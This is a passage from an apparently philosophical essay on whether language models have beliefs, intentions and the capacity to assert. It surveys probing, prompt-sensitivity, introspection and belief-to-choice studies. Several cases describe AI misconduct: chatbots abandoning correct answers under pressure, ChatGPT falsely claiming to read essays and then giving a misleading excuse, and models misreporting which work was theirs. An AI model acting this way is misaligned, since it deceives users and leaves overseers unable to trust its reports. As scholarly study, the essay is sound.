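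Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar case, arguing that models meet five conditions from theories of mental representation. A model's states must carry information about the world, cause its behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent, and a selection process must have given them this information. Part of their evidence is that probes could identify the contents of each square on the board from Othello-GPT's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

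However, they think that belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence for these dispositions suggestive, particularly when models play games, but inconclusive. Their case for representation is therefore much stronger than their case for belief.

### Quasi-beliefs and conversation threads

Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief", which lets us discuss a model's beliefs without first deciding which standard is right (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). A system quasi-believes something if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating the system as believing it. For an interpretationist, every quasi-belief is a belief. Someone with a stricter standard can agree that Claude quasi-believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain but deny that it believes this. Chalmers admits that a system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs,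 since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them.

DeVita finds explanations in terms of quasi-belief hollow, and Congdon objects that they would apply to ELIZA as well. They are right that the label explains nothing by itself, but attributing a particular quasi-belief to a model can still be informative. If a model quasi-believes that a file is corrupt, we can expect it to try to repair or replace the file, whether or not we think it has real beliefs.

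Chalmers also asks what has these quasi-beliefs. The model itself is a set of weights, which do nothing until a computer runs them. A single machine handles many conversations at once, and a conversation can move from one machine to another between replies. It can even move to a different model without seeming to end. Chalmers therefore attributes quasi-beliefs to a thread, which forms as follows:

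1. A running copy of a model processes the user's message and produces a reply.
2. The software sends the conversation so far to another copy, or back to the same one.
3. That copy uses the conversation as its context and produces the next reply.

The thread is the whole series of these steps. The record of the conversation links them, much as memory links the stages of a person's life.

If threads have quasi-beliefs, a quasi-belief can depend on the prompt and still belong to the thread. Suppose a user mentions that Biscuit is a cat, and the replies discuss litter trays. That thread quasi-believes that Biscuit is a cat. In another thread, a user mentions a horse called Biscuit, and the replies discuss hay. The two threads have different quasi-beliefs, like two people who have heard different things. A belief isn't defective because it came from what somebody just typed, since most of our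 beliefs about other people's pets come from what their owners tell us.

Congdon objects that an instruction to play a villain immediately inverts a model's quasi-beliefs. If one prompt can do this, Congdon thinks, we are dealing with predictions that depend heavily on context, not a psychological state. The objection is serious even within a single thread. Suppose the replies recommend a vet and then, after a new instruction, describe all vets as frauds. The thread's quasi-beliefs may have changed, the thread may have begun to play a part, or a different thread may have replaced it. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers wants whatever the user is talking to both to persist through the conversation and to have coherent apparent beliefs. Here the conversation continues but the apparent beliefs don't cohere, so both requirements are hard to satisfy.

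Some beliefs may belong to the model rather than to a single thread. Claude would answer "Madrid" to the question about Spain in nearly any conversation. Goldstein and Lederman look for entities with coherent and fairly simple sets of beliefs, without dividing the system too finely. By that test, it is simpler to attribute the belief about Madrid once to the model than separately to millions of threads, whereas a belief about Biscuit belongs to one thread.

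### Playing a part or changing a belief

Smith and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell a role from a belief. In one scenario, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was secure, which contradicted the facts in the prompt. But the reply also described the agent snapping to attention. People who are lying don't usually describe their own posture, so the reply reads more like fiction than a lie. When the researchers followed such prompts with "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model about itself, it almost always described itself as Gemini again.

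The results were different when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. It was very difficult to get Gemini to give up this claim, though strong evidence against the claim could work. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, and neither did giving it a much less plausible identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself.

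This is a reasonable conclusion for an interpretationist, since the claim survived where a role usually wouldn't. When asked which model it is, a model also has little to go on besides its training and the prompt. But companies often build chatbots on someone else's model and rename them, so Gemini may instead have learned to keep whatever name the developer's instructions supply. Smith and colleagues reject a similar explanation because "pretend" had a weaker effect. However, a company that names its chatbot doesn't tell it to pretend, so this comparison can't rule the explanation out.

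The persona in a prompt can largely determine how a model describes itself. In an experiment in *Stable Personas* (2026), the persona accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variation in models' self-reports, and the choice of model accounted for only 0.3 per cent. Such a self-report is therefore evidence about the persona more than the model. These figures don't extend to factual beliefs, such as what the capital of Spain is, because the personas differed only in how strongly they expressed certain characteristics.

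### Rewording and pressure

If a model has a belief, rewording a question about it shouldn't change the answer much. Earlier studies found large changes, but many of these came from how researchers scored the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six tests, with twelve versions of the instructions. One common scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. With this method, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25 to 90 per cent on a set of science questions depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second model instead judged whether the meaning of Gemma's answers was right, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

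A model's overall accuracy can stay steady when questions are reworded even if individual answers change, because newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones. Hua and colleagues therefore had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either right under all twelve versions or wrong under all twelve. For a set of especially difficult science questions, the figure was 52 per cent. These figures may overstate consistency, since a model that gave twelve different wrong answers would count as consistent. The scoring method explains much of the variation in overall accuracy, but rewording still changed whether the answer was right for about a quarter of the questions.

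More recent work suggests that wording affects larger models less. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models and measured how small changes to a prompt altered the way its parts jointly influenced the output. Training on examples of good replies and including worked examples in the prompt also reduced this effect.

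Disagreement from a user is a different kind of test, because it can be a good reason to reconsider. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports that one open model, Qwen 3 32B, changed its position at least partly in 50 to 68 per cent of comparisons, depending on which stages of the test the judge compared, but fully in only 6 to 14 per cent. Paraphrasing also affected whether a model held its position, and agreement across phrasings was only moderate.

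Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tried to identify in advance which beliefs would be less secure. A model might give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same high probability but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then fit less well with the rest of what it accepts. They define the stability of a belief P as

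γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x is any other statement in the test that the model doesn't reject, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the lowest probability of any statement that counts as one of the model's beliefs. If Pr(P | x) is above t for 88 of 100 such statements, P's stability is 0.88. Dies and colleagues used probes to estimate these probabilities in 12 open models from 2024 and 2025. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for medical treatments.

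Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged each one three times in conversation. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the typical difference was only one to three percentage points per challenge, and the 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in just 11 combinations. This is some evidence that a belief's fit with others affects how well it withstands pressure. The scores also depend on the method, so a score such as 0.88 means little on its own. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities pushed them towards 1, though it ranked the beliefs in a broadly similar order.

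### Predicting choices from a degree of belief

If interpretationism is right, the important question is whether attributing a belief to a model helps us predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this on nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was among the weakest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was among the strongest. The others were two larger Gemma models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

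They used 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, the model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it had to judge whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, was a werewolf. In the third, it had to forecast which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each model received 16 separate prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. One of the decisions was simply whether to screen the patient, for example, and the other 12 came in three forms:

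- a rule, such as to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least t;
- a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
- a comparison of costs, on which missing a case of the disease is r times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

Smolin and Wilder chose the numbers so that the three forms called for the same decision. If the probability of disease is p, the average gain from the bet is rp − (1 − p), which is zero or more when

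p ≥ 1 / (r + 1)

With r = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. A model that gives the patient a 30 per cent chance of having the disease should therefore screen under a 20 per cent rule, accept the bet, and screen when missing a case is four times as bad.

For each case, they used some of a model's replies to infer a single number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, and then used z to predict the other replies. If q is the probability that the model decides to act, their formula for each decision prompt is

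log(q / (1 − q)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0

They estimated α and β from other cases. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes the model more likely to act. Without some such restriction, the test would be too easy to pass, because a single number could encode any pattern of choices.

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder predicted all 13 decisions from the three probability answers, and then the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often these ranked cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' replies. The results for weaker models were much worse. Using two numbers instead of one barely improved the results. For the strongest models, predictions were also accurate for subjects and forms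 of decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the formula.

A stated probability was a good guide to z. For the best models, a single numerical answer gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other replies together. If such a model puts a patient's risk at 30 per cent, we can usually predict what it will decide about that patient. In weaker models, the stated number was a poorer guide. They also treated equivalent decisions differently, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the matching rule. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief that they don't consistently convert into probabilities.

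These results weaken Herrmann and Levinstein's doubts about learning a model's beliefs from bets. The models received no points, yet the strongest models made choices that fitted their stated probabilities. The results are also strong evidence of belief by the interpretationist's standard, at least in neutral conditions where nobody assigns the model a role or argues with it.

These findings won't persuade someone who holds a representational standard for belief. A risk calculator could work out a patient's risk from age and weight, print it on request, and compare it with a threshold to make each decision. One number would predict all its outputs, but few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator can't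 handle werewolves or social science experiments, whereas the same approach predicted the models' choices in all three subjects.

A further experiment tested whether a belief belongs to a model or to one conversation. For 30 cases in each subject, Smolin and Wilder had DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B reason about the case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Probabilities given after one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions made after another, but probabilities given after the same reasoning as the decision usually predicted it better. So if a model tells a user that the risk is 30 per cent, that reply is better evidence of what the model will recommend later in that conversation than of what it would recommend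 in a new one.

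## When a reply is evidence of an intention

A person can believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain without intending to tell anyone. So a reply may be good evidence that a model believes something without being evidence that the model intended to say it. "Intention" also covers several things, and a model could have some but not others.

### Goals, plans and messages

- A goal that guides output: a man at a party keeps talking because he wants to avoid an awkward silence. The goal affects what he says, but he may have no idea how his next sentence will end.
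- An intention to say a particular thing: an actress rehearsing alone intends to say "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and says it, though nobody is there to hear.
- A communicative intention, in Grice's sense: a traveller says "Madrid" to a stranger and wants him to take her word for it.

Leighton describes how easily people go from claiming that models lack communicative intentions to claiming that they have no intentions at all. The example of the man at the party shows why this is a mistake. The accounts of meaning also differ in which kinds of intention they require.

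| Where meaning comes from | Intention the model needs | What a meaningful reply would show about intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions of the language | None | Nothing |
| Training text | None, or an implicit intention to use names as others do | At most that implicit intention |
| Designers' aims | None | What the designers intended |
| Implicit intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | To say a particular thing | That the model intended to say it |
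| Communicative intentions (Grice) | To affect the user through recognition of that aim | That the model meant to tell the user something |
| The model's own states | None | Nothing, unless the states amount to an implicit intention |
| The user's interpretation | None | Nothing about the model |
| User and model adjusting to each other | Communicative for Davidson, none for the simplest players of the lantern game | Depends on the version |

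Some accounts of meaning don't require an intention, so under them we can't infer one from the fact that a reply has meaning. Even under accounts that do require one, a critic can say that the reply only looks meaningful. Either way, we need other evidence of an intention, from inside the model or from how it behaves.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* provides the best-known evidence that a model can settle on a word before reaching it. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggests that, although the model produces one token at a time, it did not wait until it had written most of the line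 to look for a rhyme.

The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme. The earlier words in the line also changed to lead up to the new ending.

A person who thinks of a punchline and then builds a joke around it does something similar. The finding is good evidence that a model can have something like an intention to say a particular word. It is weaker evidence of an intention to make a particular claim, because "rabbit" was a candidate largely for its sound. Two candidates were also active at once, whereas someone who has formed an intention has usually stopped weighing alternatives.

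G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for something closer to a decision about what to discuss. They compared a Llama model before and after its training as a chatbot, collecting 50 replies to each of eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The chatbot version's replies clustered around a few topics, while the earlier version's replies covered a wider range.

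They also forced replies to open with a particular topic, such as "Haggis is", and measured how uncertain the model was about each later token. Their measure was entropy:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v. If one token has all the probability, the entropy H is 0, and if two tokens have half each, H is about 0.69. In the chatbot version, entropy was higher when "Haggis is" followed the open prompt than when it followed a request to describe haggis, and the same was true for all eight subjects. The earlier version showed the opposite pattern.

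G. and Lindsey conclude that the chatbot version had settled on a topic before its first word, and that the forced opening conflicted with that topic. The repeated topics alone wouldn't show this, because a model could favour some topics without choosing one before it starts to write. The rise in entropy is better evidence, but an unexpected opening might raise entropy whether or not the model had planned something else.

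### "Did you mean to say that?"

Researchers can also ask a model what it intended. Its answer is worth little if it is only a plausible story, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether the answer depends on the model's earlier internal state. The experiment, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, used the fact that software can put words into a model's reply:

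1. Lindsey gave a Claude model a sentence and asked which word came to mind.
2. Instead of letting the model answer, Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually said that it was an accident.
4. Lindsey repeated the exchange, but added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the filled-in word. The model was then more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

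Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words. In Claude Opus 4.1, a matching vector reduced the rate of apologies more than a vector for an unrelated word did, but not when Lindsey added it after the filled-in word. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions, and many other models showed smaller ones. The effect also depended on adding the vector slightly over halfway through the network.

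Lindsey's explanation is that the model compares the word with its own earlier prediction of what it would say. In a chatbot, such a prediction works like an intention, because the software draws the reply from it. But the vector was applied to the words of the sentence, so it may have changed what the sentence seemed to be about, making "bread" a reasonable reply. The model may have compared the word with the sentence rather than with its earlier prediction. Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy the sentence, to check that the vector hadn't overwritten it. But a model could copy a sentence correctly and still represent it as related to bread.

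G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B. They had the model answer an open prompt and then asked it whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. When the answer did begin with inserted words, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that they were inserted. The researchers then replaced the model's stored activations for the open prompt with those for a specific one, such as the request to describe haggis. They could do this after the answer was complete, without changing the answer. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five topics and to 0.16 for the other. The same replacement could also make the model disown an answer it had freely written about something else. This happened for all eight topics, though for some it depended on when the researchers made the change.

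These are large effects, but the stored activations contain the user's request as well as any plan the model had formed. After the replacement, the model is in effect comparing its answer with a request to describe haggis. It could judge that an answer about haggis fits that request and one about pizza doesn't, even if it had never planned anything.

Lindsey is an author of both papers, so the Llama test isn't an independent replication. Other researchers have tried to repeat a different experiment of Lindsey's, in which a model has to notice an added vector and name the concept it represents. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models could detect that something was unusual even when they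 couldn't reliably identify the concept. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports that the model never succeeded in 400 trials, although they covered only two concepts and used a compressed version of the model.

There is also some doubt about what a success means. In the open models that *Introspection or entropy?* examines, adding a vector makes "yes" more likely even when the question is "Is the Earth flat?" Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase. None of these replications included the filled-in word, so that finding still needs an independent test.

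Models often accept words that aren't theirs, even without added vectors. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted answers to harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9 to 35 per cent of the inserted answers that went against its usual preference, depending on how they were inserted, and none of its own answers. But on longer software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work, and some other models were more likely to claim successes than failures. A model's statement that it meant to say something is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that it did.

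### Sticking to a message

A model can plan to end a line with "rabbit" without intending to communicate anything. To have a communicative intention, it must also aim to change what the user believes. Stone and Stojnić doubt that training produces this aim, because training rewards the text a model produces, not what the model means to communicate by it. In an example adapted from theirs, a user asks, "Which is the capital of Spain, Madrid or Barcelona? I think it's Barcelona," and the model replies "Yes, it's Madrid" because raters like to read "yes".

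This shows that training can reward something other than conveying a message, but not that it always does. Trying to convey a true claim might be an efficient way to earn high ratings, and training could then favour a model that tries to. To tell whether a trained model does try, we have to look at what it does.

Stone and Stojnić's point about commitment suggests checking whether a speaker keeps to a message while changing how to convey it. Someone who intends to tell a friend that a meeting is at six will repeat it if the friend mishears, or send a text if the line is bad. Suppose a model replies "Do not give Biscuit paracetamol", and the user, who missed the "not", writes "OK, I'll give her half a tablet." If the model objects and explains the danger, it is conveying the same message in new words. An interpretationist would count this as evidence that the model intended the user to believe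 the message. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on this view, a model could have such an intention without being conscious or intelligent.

Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which chatbots often gave up correct answers when users challenged them. A model that drops a claim as soon as the user dislikes it seems to be aiming for the user's approval rather than trying to get the user to believe the claim.

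Even a persistent model might not meet Grice's full condition, because it would also have to intend the user to believe the claim partly because they recognise its aim. One sign of this would be if the model asserted the claim without evidence to users who trusted it, but offered evidence to those who didn't. Stone and Stojnić think that newer systems, which add instructions, search results and written reasoning, only make such intentions harder to identify, but written reasoning could help. If a model wrote "She has misread my warning, so I should correct her", and deleting that sentence stopped the correction, we would have evidence of an aim directed at a particular reader.

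### Whether a model can cooperate

Grice thought that people in a conversation normally cooperate, each contributing what their shared purpose requires. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that models can't do this. Cooperation requires what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.

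Almotahari's main argument is indirect and starts from what people owe each other in conversation. Suppose someone at a station asks a stranger whether he needs help. The stranger begins to explain, and the first person cuts him off with "I was just curious. Best of luck!" Interrupting him this way is wrong because a conversation is a joint project in which people owe each other the same consideration. If a model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect in return. But a user who closes the tab while a model is replying has wronged nobody. Almotahari concludes that the model has no such respect for the user, and so isn't cooperating.

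The judgement about the tab is plausible, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. Someone who stops reading a letter halfway needn't apologise to the writer, even if the writer took great care to be helpful. Almotahari also accepts that an adult can have discursive respect for a very young child without the child owing it back. If respect can go one way between such unequal parties, a model might have it for a user who owes nothing in return. Almotahari could answer that talk with a small child isn't a normal Gricean conversation, since we don't expect the child to hint at things. But users do read hints into a model's replies, and models pick up hints in prompts.

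Almotahari suggests that we owe models nothing because ignoring what they say can't harm them or make them feel small. This may explain why closing the tab is harmless, but it doesn't explain why a system that can't be hurt would be unable to take a user's purpose into account.

Kwon (2026) tested that ability in *They Infer What You Meant* by studying how models reply when people share something, such as a finished project, and want either recognition or an evaluation. In six models from four families, a probe could read this difference from the model's internal states, but three of the six didn't act on it by default. They might criticise the code of someone who only wanted to share an achievement. When Kwon strengthened a direction in the activations that was closely tied to the difference, the replies fitted the person's purpose as well as they did after an explicit instruction.

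In Almotahari's terms, those three models represented what the user wanted but didn't give it proper weight in what they wrote. That supports a negative verdict on them, but further training could fix the problem. The verdict also doesn't depend on whether users owe models anything.

The dispute also affects Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that borrowing a name requires at most an undemanding intention to belong to a linguistic community. Almotahari replies that models aren't members of such a community, because members can speak cooperatively with one another and models can't. But Almotahari also thinks that some very young children can't speak cooperatively, and these children seem to use the same names for things as their parents. Either those children aren't members of their parents' linguistic community, or membership doesn't require the ability to speak cooperatively.

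### What it takes to assert something

Asserting something means, roughly, presenting it as true and being answerable for it. A witness who tells a court that Madrid is the capital of Spain asserts it, but an actor who says the same words in a play doesn't. The sentence is true in both cases, so a model could produce true sentences without asserting anything.

Almotahari discusses an argument by Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller that machines can assert. An airport employee who announces a gate over a loudspeaker makes an assertion. Freiman and Miller ask why a computer that makes the same announcement doesn't also make one, since passengers learn the same thing from it. Almotahari answers that passengers learn it differently. With the employee, they rely on a person who is trying to get things right for them. They may rely on the computer as they would on a clock, which shows the time without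 asserting it.

This standard makes cooperation part of assertion, so anyone who doubts the argument about closing the tab can doubt this one too. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn instead require that a system's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. They think training for accuracy may give a model's replies this function, but that current models don't meet the second requirement.

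Amanda Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT shows why the second requirement is difficult. When she asked whether it was really reading her essays, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." After she pointed out that it had quoted lines she never wrote, it said it owed her "a full, honest response" and blamed restricted links. Stone and Stojnić note that this explanation was also misleading, because it implied that ChatGPT had read some of the essays. ChatGPT used the words of someone taking responsibility, but those words had no consequences. Guinzburg could stop using ChatGPT, and OpenAI would lose a customer. OpenAI could also use her complaint to train a later model, but that would be more like repairing a product than holding a speaker to account.

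In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne argue that a reply can fall between full assertion and no assertion. They compare chatbots with children who are still learning to assert, and propose that both make "proto-assertions". This fits the mixed evidence well, since a model can correct a claim under questioning without being answerable for it. Reto Gubelmann, by contrast, argues that using language is a way of acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only a being that governs itself as an organism does can have them. On this view, even a carefully planned rhyme is only the product of a mechanism. An interpretationist would object that whether something has intentions depends on how it behaves, not on what kind of thing it is.

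Almotahari goes further and doubts that models understand what it is for an English sentence to be true. The argument relies on Michael Dummett's comparison with chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, wouldn't understand winning. Similarly, nobody understands truth without knowing how to aim at it when asserting things. According to Almotahari, aiming at truth requires discursive respect, which models lack.

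The comparison with chess counts against this last step. A chess program can steer its moves towards a win without respecting its opponent, so a model might steer its sentences towards truth without respecting its users. Even if Almotahari is right, the conclusion concerns what a model understands, and a sentence can be true when the system that produced it doesn't understand what truth is.

### Speaking for a user or a company

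Suppose Luis asks a model to write an email telling Ana that he can't come on Friday. He reads the draft, "I'm sorry, but I can't make it on Friday", and sends it. "I" refers to Luis, who is telling Ana something and is answerable for it. Leighton gives email drafting as an example where a communicative intention is plainly present but need not be in the model. Here, Luis has the intention, and the model helped him word it.

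If Luis instead asks for the capital of Spain because he doesn't know it, and the model replies "Madrid", he can't be the speaker who means that Madrid is the capital, since his intention was to find out the answer.

Suppose Luis has a model write an email to Ana and sends it without reading it. The model has added that his daughter is ill, which is false. Ana can fairly hold him responsible for the claim, as she could if he had signed a letter without reading it. But he didn't intend to make the claim in either case, so someone can be responsible for a claim without intending to make it.

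A company can be answerable in the same way. Stone and Stojnić cite work by Philip Nickel, and by Green and Michel, in defence of the idea that older text-generating systems speak as proxies for the people who design and deploy them. A bank's form letter is a simple example. Nickel adds that law or convention can assign responsibility for a machine's speech to somebody else, so the idea can extend to chatbots, whose designers don't choose each message.

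An airline's chatbot might tell a customer that she can claim a refund after her flight when the airline's rules don't allow it. She can reasonably take the reply as the airline's word, because the airline put the chatbot on its website to answer such questions. Nobody at the airline intended to tell her this, but the airline is answerable for the reply because it gave the chatbot that job.

This reasoning applies less easily to a general assistant. When Claude tells a user that Madrid is the capital of Spain, it would be odd to say that Anthropic has told the user so. Anthropic may be responsible for a wrong answer, but in the way a manufacturer is responsible for a faulty thermometer.

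None of this establishes what a model intends. A government can deliver a message through an ambassador, who intends to convey it, or through a loudspeaker, which has no intentions. Similarly, Luis's email is his apology once he sends it, whether the model had chosen an apology before writing the first word or arrived at one token by token.
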